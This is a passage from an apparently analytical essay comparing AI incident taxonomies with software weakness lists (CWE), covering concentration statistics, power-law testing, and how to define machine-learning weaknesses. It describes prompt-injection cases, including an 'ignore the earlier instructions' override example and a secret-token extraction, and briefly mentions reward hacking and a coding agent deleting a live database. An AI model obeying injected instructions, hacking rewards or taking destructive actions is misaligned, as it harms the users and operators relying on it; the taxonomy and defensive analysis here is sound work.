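For three categories with 10, 20 and 70 labels, the multipliers are −2, 0 and 2, so the Gini coefficient is (−20 + 0 + 140) / 300, or 0.4. Categories of equal size give 0. The maximum for *m* categories is (*m* − 1) / *m*, which is 0.875 for eight categories and almost 1 for several hundred.

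A weakness of the Gini coefficient is that it depends on how many rare or empty categories a taxonomy includes. Adding eight categories with no incidents to Gao and colleagues' scheme would raise its Gini coefficient from 0.49 to 0.74, but would not change the top-four share or the effective number of categories.

### The 874 incidents in eight categories and in three

All these measures need shares that add up to 100%, so the calculation uses Gao and colleagues' 1,350 labels instead of their percentages of incidents.

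| Category | Labels | Share | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | 440 | 0.326 | 0.1062 |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 0.210 | 0.0439 |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 0.200 | 0.0400 |
| Malicious use | 242 | 0.179 | 0.0321 |
| Fine-tuning data | 66 | 0.049 | 0.0024 |
| Data management | 27 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| Data leakage and privacy breaches | 18 | 0.013 | 0.0002 |
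| Pre-training data | 4 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| Total | 1,350 | 1 | 0.225 |

One divided by 0.225 is 4.4, so the eight categories are about as concentrated as 4.4 equally common categories. Reliability alone contributes nearly half of the sum, while the four smallest categories together contribute just over 1%. The number of incidents involving pre-training data could triple without visibly changing the result.

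Gao and colleagues also group the eight categories into three themes: data concerns (97 labels), model behaviour (741), and misuse and exploitation (512). They count data leakage as model behaviour. The same formulas give very different results for the themes than for the categories.

| Measure | Eight categories | Three themes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest | 33% | 55% |
| Share of the top two | 54% | 93% |
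| Sum of squared shares | 0.225 | 0.450 |
| Effective number | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Changing the categories has halved the effective number, although the incidents and their labels are the same. Merging categories cannot lower the sum of squared shares, because (*a* + *b*)² is at least as large as *a*² + *b*² for any two shares *a* and *b*. Using broader categories can therefore make the same incidents look more concentrated.

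The Gini coefficient, by contrast, falls from 0.49 to 0.32, because merging the categories into themes removed several very small categories that had made the sizes look unequal. The themes are therefore less concentrated than the categories by this measure, although they are twice as concentrated by the other.

An incident labelled with both unreliable behaviour and biased output has two labels in the model behaviour theme. Counting it once per theme would lower that theme's total, but the published totals don't show how many incidents this affects.

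### Why eight categories cannot be compared with hundreds

Here are the same measures for the eight AI categories and for GCVE's list of software weaknesses.

| Measure | AI incidents, 8 categories | Software, about 730 types |
|---|---|---|
| Top-four share | 91.5% | 30% |
| Effective number | 4.4 | 25 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.49 | 0.90 |

AI incidents appear far more concentrated than software by the top-four share and the effective number, but less concentrated by the Gini coefficient. Most of this disagreement arises because the two lists differ in length.

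If AI incidents were spread evenly over the eight categories, the top four would still hold 50% of the labels, well above software's 30%, and the effective number could not exceed eight. Software's Gini is high partly because CWE contains many types that hardly ever occur. About 100 types in GCVE's list have only one record each. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same long tail in datasets of real vulnerabilities, where most types are rare and many have only one or two examples. The eight AI categories came from interviews with developers, who had little reason to mention failures that almost nobody had encountered.

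Measured concentration depends on how broad the categories are, as well as how many there are. "Reliability and robustness" covers both a car that runs a red light and a chatbot that invents a court case. An equally broad software category might be "the program handles input badly", which would include cross-site scripting, SQL injection and dozens of other types.

### What a fair comparison requires

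1. Use categories of similar breadth. Each list should cover all of its records, and no category should contain another. The rolled-up totals that Galhardo and colleagues calculated for 2019 fail this condition. They give 2,455 vulnerabilities for injection and 2,461 for improper encoding, presumably in large part the same ones.

2. Apply the same labelling rule. If coders can give an AI incident several causes, software analysts should be able to give a vulnerability several weaknesses. Both groups need the same instructions for unknown causes. The AI labels should also describe technical causes, because "malicious use" has no counterpart in a list of software weaknesses.

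3. Draw samples of equal size. A random sample of 1,350 mappings from GCVE's list would contain only about 200 of the 730 types, because most of the rare ones would be missing. The effective number would hardly change, falling from about 25 to 24, but any measure that depends on the number of types would. Repeating the draw many times and averaging the results avoids relying on one lucky sample.

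4. Calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole incidents. For Gao and colleagues' data, this means drawing 874 incidents at random from the 874, with replacement, and keeping all the labels of each one. Some incidents will appear twice and others not at all. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. Resampling individual labels would be wrong because the labels of one incident are related. For software, the unit to resample is the CVE record.

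5. Separate the results by period, because labelling habits change. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts* shows that the share of CWE-119, the general entry for memory buffer errors, fell in recent years while that of out-of-bounds write, a specific kind of buffer error, rose in tandem. The number of CVE records with no CWE also increased significantly in 2024. In the following year, according to MITRE, the proportion of records that arrived with a CWE label from their publisher rose from 53% to 67%.

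The fourth step requires each incident's labels, but the published table contains only totals. A rough calculation that treats all 1,350 labels as independent puts the effective number between 4.3 and 4.6. The true interval may be somewhat wider or narrower, but sampling error clearly matters much less than merging the categories, which moved the result from 4.4 to 2.2.

For the first step, MITRE already has a suitable scheme for software. Its *Comprehensive Categorization for Software Assurance Trends* places every weakness in exactly one of 22 broad groups and is meant partly for tracking trends in vulnerability data. MITRE warns that the groups vary widely in size because CWE covers some areas in more detail than others. The uneven detail matters less for this purpose because it affects how many weaknesses a group contains more than how many vulnerabilities it has.

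Other broad lists leave gaps. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of security tasks for AI agents, covers 185 weaknesses. The OWASP Top 10:2025, a well-known list of software security risks, has no category for 71 of them, including most memory errors. The benchmark therefore uses ten classes of its own, which cover 694 of CWE's 956 weaknesses. Many of the rest concern hardware.

### Sorting software flaws into eight groups

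GCVE's list doesn't show which of MITRE's 22 groups each type belongs to, but grouping the most common types by name allows a rough comparison. The 50 most common types account for 119,343 mappings, or 81% of the total. The table puts them into eight groups, the same number as in Gao and colleagues' scheme.

| Group | Examples | Mappings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Cross-site scripting, SQL injection | 48,873 | 41% |
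| Access control | Missing authorization, cross-site request forgery | 26,262 | 22% |
| Memory and arithmetic | Buffer overflows, use after free | 20,727 | 17% |
| Files and paths | Path traversal, dangerous uploads | 8,086 | 7% |
| Resource use | Uncontrolled consumption, race conditions | 3,896 | 3% |
| Input validation | Improper input validation | 3,882 | 3% |
| Information exposure | Sensitive data in log files | 3,819 | 3% |
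| Unverified destinations and signatures | Open redirects, unchecked certificates | 3,798 | 3% |

Some of these placements are debatable. The table classes deserialization of untrusted data as injection, as Galhardo and colleagues do, and cross-site request forgery as access control, as *CWE-bench* does. *CWE-bench* also classes path traversal as access control, but the table puts it in a separate file-handling group.

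After this sorting, the difference between AI and software almost disappears. The top four software groups hold 87% of the mappings, compared with 91.5% of the labels for AI. The effective number is 3.9 for software and 4.4 for AI, and the Gini coefficients are 0.51 and 0.49.

The sorting leaves out the other 28,022 mappings, which belong to nearly 700 rarer types. If all of them were forms of injection, software's effective number would fall to 3.0. If they filled the smaller groups as evenly as possible, it would rise to 5.4. The AI figure lies between the two, so software could be more or less concentrated than AI, depending on how the omitted mappings are classified.

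The boundaries between the groups matter just as much. If cross-site scripting gets its own group and input validation joins unverified destinations and signatures, there are still eight groups, but the effective number rises from 3.9 to 5.8. Splitting the AI reliability category into two equal halves, perhaps one for vehicles and robots and one for everything else, would also raise the AI figure to 5.8.

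GCVE's list is incomplete too. It has 23,004 records for cross-site scripting, fewer than the 25,177 that Mell and colleagues used in their study two years earlier. GCVE's page on SQL injection shows about three times as many records as the list does. If the omissions affect some groups more than others, the shares will be wrong.

Labelling errors are probably a smaller problem for broad groups than for narrow types. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) describes a vulnerability that NVD's analysts labelled as missing authentication, although the program authenticated its users but failed to tie them to the right identity. In another case, the analysts labelled a flaw that let an attacker run Python code as database injection. Both mistakes change the counts for specific weaknesses but leave each vulnerability in its broad group.

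Other AI counts give similar results. The effective number of categories is about 4.5 out of a possible 7 for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's labels of 988 incidents, and 4.9 out of a possible 5 for the 150 production failures in *Compound AI System Reliability*. These schemes categorize failures very differently, so the similarity between 4.4 and 4.5 may be a coincidence.

At this level of detail, I see no good evidence that AI incidents are more or less concentrated than software vulnerabilities. Software shows a useful kind of concentration only at a finer level, where two of about 730 narrow types, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, account for 22% of GCVE's mappings. Developers know how to prevent both. The AI records have no equivalent list of narrow types.

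The 440 reliability labels could come from five flaws with 88 incidents each, or from 110 flaws with four each. The eight-category figure would be 4.4 in both cases, but a developer who fixed the five most common flaws would address every reliability incident in the first case and fewer than 5% in the second. AI incident records can therefore be concentrated in a few failure categories without the concentration in specific flaws that makes a short list of software weaknesses so useful.

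Completing the comparison requires three sets of counts:

- **Software by group.** For each CVE record, the date, all its CWE labels and the MITRE group of each label. The dataset *cve cwe cvss refurbished* already lists a CWE pillar for CVE records, so anyone with a copy could calculate the pillar totals.
- **AI causes.** For each AI incident, the date and every technical cause, with known and potential causes marked. The full set of GMF labels would supply this for part of AIID.
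- **Narrower AI types.** A list detailed enough to divide "reliability" into flaws that a developer could fix separately. Without it, the comparison can't go below the level of broad groups.

### Testing for a power law

Category sizes follow a power law if the probability that a category has *x* records is proportional to *x*^−α for all *x* above some minimum. The exponent α determines how quickly that probability falls as *x* increases. A distribution can have a few large categories without meeting this condition.

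A quick check for a power law is to plot the data on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, show that fitting such a line gives biased and inaccurate estimates of the exponent. They recommend maximum likelihood, which chooses the exponent that makes the observed data most probable.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) sets out a fuller procedure. The researcher estimates the exponent and the minimum, then tests whether the data plausibly follow the fitted curve. One test is to generate many artificial datasets from that curve and check how often they stray from it as far as the real data do. If they rarely do, the power law is a poor fit.

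Passing this test is not enough, because another distribution may fit as well or better. The last step is to compare the power law with alternatives such as the exponential and the log-normal, in which the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve. For each one, the researcher calculates

*R = log-likelihood of the power law − log-likelihood of the alternative*

A positive *R* favours the power law and a negative *R* favours the alternative. But *R* varies by chance, and *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) warns that its sign alone is unreliable. The researcher also has to check whether *R* is far enough from zero, given how much the individual observations vary.

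Gao and colleagues labelled 874 incidents, but a test of how category sizes are distributed has a sample size of only eight, one for each category. Fitting a power law to all eight counts gives a log-likelihood of about −51.2, and an exponential starting at the same minimum gives about −48.8. The difference, *R*, is −2.4, which slightly favours the exponential. Its standard error is about 3.8, so a difference at least this large would occur by chance roughly half the time. The test is also meant for much larger samples, so this result is approximate.

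The counts don't look much like a power law, since they fall gradually from 440 to 242 and then drop to 66. But with only eight counts, the test can't rule one out. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) makes the same point about small samples in general. Eight categories, or three, are too few to support a claim that AI incidents follow a power law.

GCVE's 730 types are enough to test properly for a power law, but the result would be hard to interpret. The standard comparison assumes independent observations, and the sizes of CWE types aren't independent, because MITRE sets the boundaries between types and a label moved out of one type usually goes into another. A power law might disappear after a relabelling like the CWE-CVE Benchmark's, which roughly doubled the number of distinct labels.

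Whether the counts follow a power law or a log-normal distribution makes little practical difference for prevention. If 25 types account for two-thirds of the mappings, they do so under either distribution.

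## Deciding what counts as a machine-learning weakness

To compare AI failures with software flaws in detail, researchers need a list of narrowly defined machine-learning weaknesses. CWE contains the beginnings of one. In version 4.20, released in April 2026, MITRE selected 17 of CWE's 944 weaknesses as relevant to products that use AI. Thirteen are software mistakes that also occur in products without AI, such as path traversal and missing authorization. The other four appear in MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*.

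### The four AI-specific entries

| Entry | The mistake | Example | Change in CWE 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | The product does not properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to make it recognise the wrong thing | An altered road sign misleads a driverless car | New description |
| CWE-1426 | The product does not adequately check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | A support chatbot gives one customer another's address | New notes |
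| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts in a way that leaves a language model unable to tell the developer's instructions from outside text | A user's message overrides the developer's instructions | New examples |
| CWE-1434 | The product's settings make a generative model produce too many errors | A tool that summarises medical records uses a setting that makes its wording too random | None |

The last column comes from MITRE's list of changes in CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026. None of the 16 new weaknesses appears to be in the AI-specific group, so it still has four members. MITRE also added a way to record the phase of AI development in which a mistake arises. This could help separate training flaws from deployment flaws once the entries include the phase.

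The CWE Program (2025) announced the newest of the four, CWE-1434, in September 2025. CWE-1039, which dates from 2018, is the oldest and by far the broadest. Its entry in version 4.20, MITRE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, covered image and speech recognition, automated cyber defence and chatbots. It had no narrower entries below it, which MITRE thought might reflect a lack of research into classifying such weaknesses.

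The label "AI-specific" is also approximate. GCVE's page with that title includes a flaw that let attackers bypass security policies in Cisco products through the Snort detection engine. Snort mainly compares network traffic with written rules, so this flaw may have nothing to do with machine learning. CWE-1039 allows such a label because its wording covers any automated recognition.

In version 4.20, MITRE also listed CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 under its heading for general software weaknesses, which often occur in products without AI. Listing CWE-1434 there makes little sense because it concerns model settings, which a product without a model doesn't have. Adding up the entries under both headings counts these three twice, giving 20 weaknesses instead of 17.

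### Separating the attack from the flaw

MITRE's AI working group has often discussed how to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit. MITRE says this is difficult partly because much recent research has focused on attacks. The distinction matters, for example, in prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into the text that a language model receives.

The January 2026 version of MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (CWE-1427) gives a simple example. A program asks the user for two CWE numbers and inserts them into a prompt that tells a chatbot to explain the difference between them. An attacker types "CWE-78" as the second number, followed by an instruction to ignore the earlier instructions and write a pirate poem about parrots. The chatbot explains the two weaknesses and then starts talking like a pirate.

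CVE-2024-3303, which appears in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, is a more serious case. It affected GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. The table separates the attack, the flaw and the harm in both cases, and its description of GitLab's flaw comes from the CWE label.

| | Pirate poem | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Adding an instruction to a CWE number | Adding instructions to text that reaches the model |
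| Flaw | The program puts unchecked text into the prompt | The prompt does not keep outside text apart from GitLab's instructions |
| Possible harm | A silly answer | An outsider reads a private discussion |
| Repair | Accept only "CWE-" followed by digits | Install a corrected version of GitLab |

The repair for the first program works because valid input has a fixed form, but a chatbot that handles complaints has to accept almost any sentence. Parameterized queries keep commands separate from data in databases, but language models have no equally reliable way to do this. MITRE notes that a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

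The same attack can also exploit different flaws. MITRE calls "prompt injection" an "attack-oriented term" and warns that the root cause may be a different weakness. In another of its examples, a developer puts a secret token in the instructions for a joke-telling bot, and a user gets the bot to reveal it. MITRE first suggests instructing the bot to refuse such requests, then recommends keeping secrets out of the instructions, so that the bot has none to reveal even if it complies.

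Different flaws can lead to the same harm, too. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to steal a model. A thief can copy the file that contains it, or query it many times and train an imitation on the answers. The owner loses control of the model either way, but better file permissions would stop only the first method. A category called "model theft" would combine both methods.

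MITRE's entries overlap on jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to ignore its restrictions. In version 4.20, CWE-1039 used jailbreaking as an example and equated it with prompt injection, while the guidance for CWE-1427 says jailbreaking may have a different root cause. Two careful analysts could therefore give the same jailbreak different labels.

CWE 5.0 introduces an "Overlaps" relationship for entries that cover some of the same flaws. In draft test data, MITRE (2026) also tags an alternative name as "Attack-Focused". Such a tag would let people search for a familiar attack without using its name for the flaw itself.

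GCVE lists only 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, the prompt-injection entry. The entry has existed only since November 2024, and analysts may have filed similar flaws elsewhere, so the small number does not show that prompt injection is rare.

### The dispute over extending CWE

One side of this dispute sees AI systems as software with the usual software problems. MITRE writes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses that appear in most kinds of software. It cites a 2023 CISA article by Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring, whose title calls AI "no exception" to the need for secure design.

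A case in MITRE's prompt-injection entry supports this view. A software library used a language model to write database queries and displayed the results as charts. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the library run any Python code instead of the code for a chart. The attack began by misleading the model, but it was dangerous because the library ran code without adequate restrictions. Developers can fix that code-injection weakness without changing the model.

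MITRE does not give a figure for how many AI vulnerabilities have such causes. The CVE system was also designed around flaws in identifiable products, so its records probably over-represent problems that a vendor can fix in code.

Others argue that flaws in models are too different for existing methods. Bieringer and colleagues say that simply applying cybersecurity reporting to AI security is "doomed to fail". They argue this partly because attackers can fool almost any kind of model by altering its inputs, so another report of a model with this vulnerability adds little. An attack may also work on one query and fail on the next, and there can be hundreds of ways to construct it.

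Bieringer and colleagues add that defences for large models are hard to evaluate, and some flaws may have no fix. Even finding a flaw's source can be impossible, because the same behaviour might come from poor data, a reused model or faulty code.

Another objection concerns failures that involve no attacker. Bieringer and colleagues define a weakness as a type of fault that someone can exploit, and deliberately exclude non-security flaws. Under that definition, a hiring model that rejects qualified women has no weakness unless an attacker can exploit its bias. Because unreliable performance is the largest category in several counts of AI incidents, a list of exploitable flaws would miss many of the failures in AIID.

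Supporters of CWE can reply that software flaws are not always predictable either. CWE has long included race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first, so the same program may work a thousand times and then fail. MITRE defines CWE-1434 by an "unacceptably high rate" of bad outputs. It also considers insecure behaviour a weakness whether it comes from design, code, settings or data.

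Developers can still mitigate a weakness that has no patch. For CWE-1039, MITRE suggests that a system could estimate its own uncertainty and pass doubtful cases to a person or a backup program. CWE also covers more in practice than its definition suggests. MITRE's list of changes includes an entry for inaccurate comments in source code, which an attacker can rarely exploit directly. An entry for training data that omits some of a product's users would fit the definition about as well.

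Critics can reasonably reply that backup measures work well when a model is one part of a larger product, but that a system that scores benefit claims offers little besides the model's judgement. A human reviewer helps only if they can recognise a wrong score. Critics can also object that CWE-1039 requires developers to handle altered inputs "properly". If no known defence is reliable, it is unclear what they would have to do to comply.

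Bieringer and colleagues make a stronger case against copying CVE than against copying CWE. A flaw that recurs in many models may not need a new record each time, but its recurrence is a reason to include it in a list of types. A machine-learning taxonomy can use existing CWE entries for ordinary mistakes and add entries for model flaws that can cause failures without an attacker. It then needs another criterion in place of exploitability, because otherwise every wrong answer would be evidence of a weakness.

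### What a statistical weakness requires

A single query can demonstrate SQL injection. A single bad translation proves much less, because every translation model makes mistakes. To show that a model has a statistical flaw, a researcher has to specify four things:

- **Population.** The inputs to which the claim applies.
- **Error rate.** The share of those inputs on which the model makes a defined mistake.
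- **Threshold.** The highest rate that is acceptable for this use.
- **Sample.** Enough randomly chosen inputs to tell whether the rate is above or below the threshold.

Suppose a company that translates social media posts suspects that its model turns harmless posts in an Arabic dialect into threats. The population is every harmless post in that dialect that users submit during one month. An error is a translation that adds a threat. Before testing, the company decides to accept at most one error per 1,000 posts. Bilingual reviewers then check random samples.

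| Test | Errors | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 posts | 1 | 0.20% | 0.005% to 1.1% | Cannot tell |
| 5,000 posts | 12 | 0.24% | 0.12% to 0.42% | Above the threshold |
| 5,000 new posts after adding dialect text to the training data | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.07% | Below the threshold |

The first test measured twice the acceptable rate but was too small to prove anything. Even a perfect score on 500 posts would not have cleared the model. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* posts is

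*chance of no errors = (1 − 0.001)ⁿ*

With 500 posts, this is about 61%. It does not fall below 5% until the sample reaches 2,995 posts.

The choice of population can hide the flaw. Suppose dialect posts make up 5% of all posts, and the original model makes the same mistake on only 0.05% of the others. Its overall error rate is then about 0.06%, well below the threshold, but posts in the dialect are wrongly labeled as threats nearly five times as often as other posts.

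The right threshold also depends on how people use the model. Bieringer and colleagues point out that confusing red with green matters more in a driverless car than at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. A taxonomy entry should therefore explain how to set the threshold instead of giving one number for every product.

Random samples are a poor guide to deliberate attacks. If 0.24% of ordinary posts trigger a false threat, someone who tries 2,000 of them has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. For security, the population should be attacks that use a stated method and number of attempts. MITRE advises repeating each prompt-injection test several times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, and retesting whenever the model changes.

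A high error rate shows that a model fails, but not why. In the example, the improvement after retraining suggests that the model had seen too little dialect text. A stronger test would retrain a second copy with the same amount of other text. If only the copy with the dialect text improved, the company could be more confident about the cause. "Too little training data from a group the product serves" could then count as a weakness, and the error rate would be evidence that this model has it.

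### Reporting flaws that have no patch

In ordinary software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and waits an agreed time before publishing it, so that the maker can prepare a fix. A flaw in a machine-learning model may still have no fix when that time runs out.

Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful prompts and other inputs in "disclosure datasets" and share them in batches. Developers could use each batch to make their next models safer. This spreads the work of preparing the data, but a model that learns to reject the published prompts may still accept reworded versions. Waiting for a batch could also delay warnings to users.

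Many companies keep their models and training data secret, so outsiders cannot always reproduce a flaw. Bieringer and colleagues suggest identifying the mechanism behind the flaw and demonstrating it on a public model with different data. For instance, if a certain string makes one language model repeat private training data, researchers can try the string on another. A successful test would also help in building a taxonomy, because it would show that the flaw is not limited to one product. The approach fails if the person reporting the flaw has misunderstood the mechanism.

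Coordinated flaw disclosure extends this kind of process to problems such as bias, which can do harm without an attacker. Secrecy is harder to justify for these problems because publishing a biased model's error rates does little to help attackers, and people the model has wrongly rejected may need the information to appeal.

A useful report would identify the exact model version and give the population, error rate, threshold and sample, so that the company could repeat the test. The company could close the report when a new random sample shows that the error rate is below the threshold, even if the model still makes occasional mistakes.

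### A decision procedure

An incident can have several causes, so the researcher should take them one at a time and ask these questions in order.

1. **What was wrong before the harm occurred?** Describe the condition without naming the attack or the harm. If the evidence does not allow this, record the cause as unknown and stop.
2. **Did someone do harm with a system that worked as its maker intended?** If no safeguard failed, classify the case as misuse. Count a missing safeguard as a flaw only if the law, the maker's own policy or normal practice required one at the time.
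3. **Was the problem how people made decisions or supervised the system?** If so, classify it as an organisational failure.
4. **Would the same mistake and the same repair exist if a conventional program replaced the model?** If so, it is an ordinary software weakness. Use the existing CWE entry.
5. **Does the problem depend on the model, its training data, its settings or the way the product uses it?** If so, it is a candidate machine-learning weakness. Accept it only if developers can change the condition and a test can measure the effect. Otherwise, set the case aside for review.

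| Condition | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster copies a voice with a tool made for voice cloning | Misuse | The tool did what its maker intended |
| Police arrest a man over a machine translation that nobody checked | Organisational failure | An officer could have asked an Arabic speaker |
| A library runs any Python code that a model writes | Ordinary software weakness, CWE-94 | Unchecked code from any source would need the same restrictions |
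| A coding agent has unnecessary permission to delete a company's live database | Ordinary software weakness, CWE-250 | A conventional program should not have that permission either |
| A translation model has seen too little text in a dialect | Machine-learning weakness | More dialect text may reduce a measurable error |
| A prompt mixes outside text with the developer's instructions | Machine-learning weakness, CWE-1427 | The usual ways of separating commands from data are less reliable for a language model |

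Prompt construction is the most borderline case. MITRE places it (CWE-1427) under command injection, an ordinary software weakness, because both involve putting unchecked text into a command. This taxonomy counts it as a machine-learning weakness because it needs a different fix, but should keep the link to command injection.

The coding agent may also have more than one flaw. Removing its permission to delete the live database would prevent that accident. If the agent also mistook the live database for a test copy, the researcher should treat that mistake as a second condition. The mistake would become a candidate machine-learning weakness if repeated tests showed that the agent confused the two too often, and if developers could identify something to change.

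## Building weakness categories from incident records

The decision procedure sorts one condition at a time, so applying it to several hundred incidents produces a long list of conditions, many of which describe the same flaw in different words. To group these conditions, a researcher can derive categories from the incidents, take them from existing research, or use a starting set of categories and add to it when an incident doesn't fit.

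### Starting from the incidents

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, derived failure categories from incident cases to show that many AI products don't work. From more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository, they kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and its failure caused the reported harm. They divided up the cases and tagged each with an element or cause of failure. They met between sessions to update, merge and group the tags, and ended with ten categories in four groups.

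| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Software claims to detect "criminality" from a face |
| | Practically impossible | Predictive policing needs accurate crime data that do not exist |
| Engineering failures | Design failures | Voice recognition flags 97% of English tests as suspicious |
| | Implementation failures | Idaho bases a benefits formula on records full of errors |
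| | Missing safety features | An accidental wave can switch off a smoke alarm |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness issues | A search engine answers a question about seizures with advice on what not to do |
| | Failure under adversarial attacks | A 3D-printed mask fools face recognition |
| | Unanticipated interactions | Police run face searches with unsuitable photos |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | Accountants do most of the work of an "AI" bookkeeper |
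| | Misrepresented capabilities | Amazon promotes face recognition to police with a lower threshold than it later recommends |

The "impossible tasks" group, which covers products that nobody should build, shows a strength of building categories from incident records. Security researchers would probably never have created this category, because they look for flaws that someone can exploit and a vendor can repair.

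The other groups are less useful to an engineer. The label "design failures" does not identify a particular repair, and some of the causes are guesses. Raji and colleagues classed the English tests as design failures because the system seemed to favour catching cheats over protecting innocent students, but they acknowledge they cannot be sure the developers trained it that way. Hoffmann used the same case as an example of failed human oversight.

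Bottom-up coding also misses whatever the records or the filter leave out. Raji and colleagues excluded what they call "meta" failures, in which the surrounding infrastructure or environment caused harm through the AI system. This kept their attention on the technology itself, but it left their categories with no obvious place for a failure in which someone connected a sound model to the wrong network.

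### Starting from known failure modes

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues from Microsoft and Harvard worked from the top down. They started with the research literature, which had produced more than 200 papers on attacks alone in two years. They tried an early version of their list of failure modes with Microsoft teams, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments, then revised it.

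Eleven of the list's 17 failure modes are intentional, meaning an attacker causes them. Examples include data poisoning and membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The six unintentional modes are reward hacking (the system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted), side effects, distributional shifts, natural adversarial examples, common corruption such as tilted or noisy images, and incomplete testing.

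This approach can cover failures that would never appear in incident records. A patient whose hospital record leaks through membership inference may have no way of finding out, in which case journalists have nothing to report. A taxonomy should keep such a flaw even if it has no recorded incidents.

But the list reflects what researchers had studied. Nearly two-thirds of its entries are attacks, although five years later Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Position* that AI security incidents did not yet seem widespread, and that model vulnerabilities are often well known even when nobody knows whether attackers use them. Meanwhile, a chatbot that invents a court case fits none of the six unintentional modes well. "Incomplete testing" comes closest, but it would also cover almost any other failure.

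Naming entries after attacks can also split one weakness across several entries. The list separates altering the input to a model from fooling a model with a physical object, such as specially printed glasses. Both attacks exploit a model's failure to handle altered inputs properly, so a list of weaknesses needs only one entry for them. Siva Kumar and colleagues also chose not to prescribe defences, because the right defence depends on the situation. That is reasonable for a catalogue of threats, but researchers then lack the information to group flaws by remedy.

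### Adding to a list as incidents require

In practice, GMF is closer to a mixture of the two methods. Pittaras and McGregor describe it as bottom-up because its annotators can create a new label whenever none fits. But many of the labels, such as "Concept Drift", come from machine-learning research, and each annotator starts with the list earlier annotators left. New labels need a name of about one to three words and a description of no more than about 30.

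The order in which annotators review incidents can affect a list that grows this way. If the 200th incident leads to a new category for unsafe default settings, earlier incidents with the same flaw will stay under other labels until someone rereads them. Annotators may also put an incident under a familiar label that doesn't quite fit to avoid creating a new one, or create a second label for a flaw that already has one. GMF's published example uses "Limited Training Data", while its list of common causes has "Limited Dataset". The label may have been renamed, but if both labels were in use, they would split the count for one flaw.

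For a weakness taxonomy, the mixed method is still the best choice. CWE's 17 AI-related entries cover ordinary software mistakes and GMF's failure causes cover problems with data and models, so together they make a good starting list. To reduce the list's influence, the researcher can describe the flaws in the first 50 incidents before looking at it. Any flaw that doesn't match an entry then shows a gap in the list. Whenever the researcher adds a category, someone should search the earlier incidents for it.

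### From an incident to a category

A test of Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, shows how to identify a weakness from a reported failure. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California used the service to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. Nobody was arrested because of the test, but the steps are the same for an incident.

1. **Extract the causal claim and its evidence.** The software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress. The ACLU had used the default threshold, which is how confident the software must be before it reports a match. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%, but Raji and colleagues found that its own blog posts and campaigns had used 80% or 85%. The company and its critics therefore agree that the setting was too low for police work, which makes the evidence unusually strong.
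2. **Remove the harm and the actor.** Leave out Amazon, the police and the danger of a wrongful arrest. The same flaw could affect a shop that looks for known thieves.
3. **State the flaw in one sentence.** "The product's default threshold produces too many false matches for a use that its maker promotes."
4. **Group flaws that share a remedy.** The remedy here is a safer default, or a product that makes the buyer choose a threshold before using it. A face recognition model that has seen too few dark-skinned faces also produces false matches, but it needs better training data, so it belongs in another group.
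5. **Set the abstraction level.** Aim for the detail of a CWE base entry. "Unsafe model setting" is too broad to suggest a specific repair and would be a class. "Default match threshold too low for a promoted use" is about right for a base. A variant for police software is worth adding only if police software needs a different repair.
6. **Write inclusion and exclusion rules.** Include products whose manuals recommend a higher threshold, since many buyers will never change the default. Exclude cases in which a customer lowers a safe one.

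Raji and colleagues classify this case as a misrepresented capability. Their category describes the seller's conduct, which consumer protection law could remedy, while the weakness entry describes a setting that an engineer can change. Both are correct, but putting them in one list would again confuse causes with conduct.

Some incidents require the researcher to repeat these steps. Idaho's benefits formula, which set limits on care for people with disabilities, had at least two faults. Its developers had to discard two-thirds of their records because of errors before they could produce the formula. The people who reviewed appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. The poor data could be evidence of a machine-learning weakness, but the reviewers' lack of authority is an organisational failure that better records would not have fixed.

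The first step is often the hardest because there is little evidence. In June 2024, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities and found that only three contained reproducible cases. They want reports of security incidents to describe the system's purpose, its supply chain and the security measures already in place. They suggest that researchers could eventually use these details to derive general weaknesses from incidents, as CWE does for software.

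### When to split a category and when to merge two

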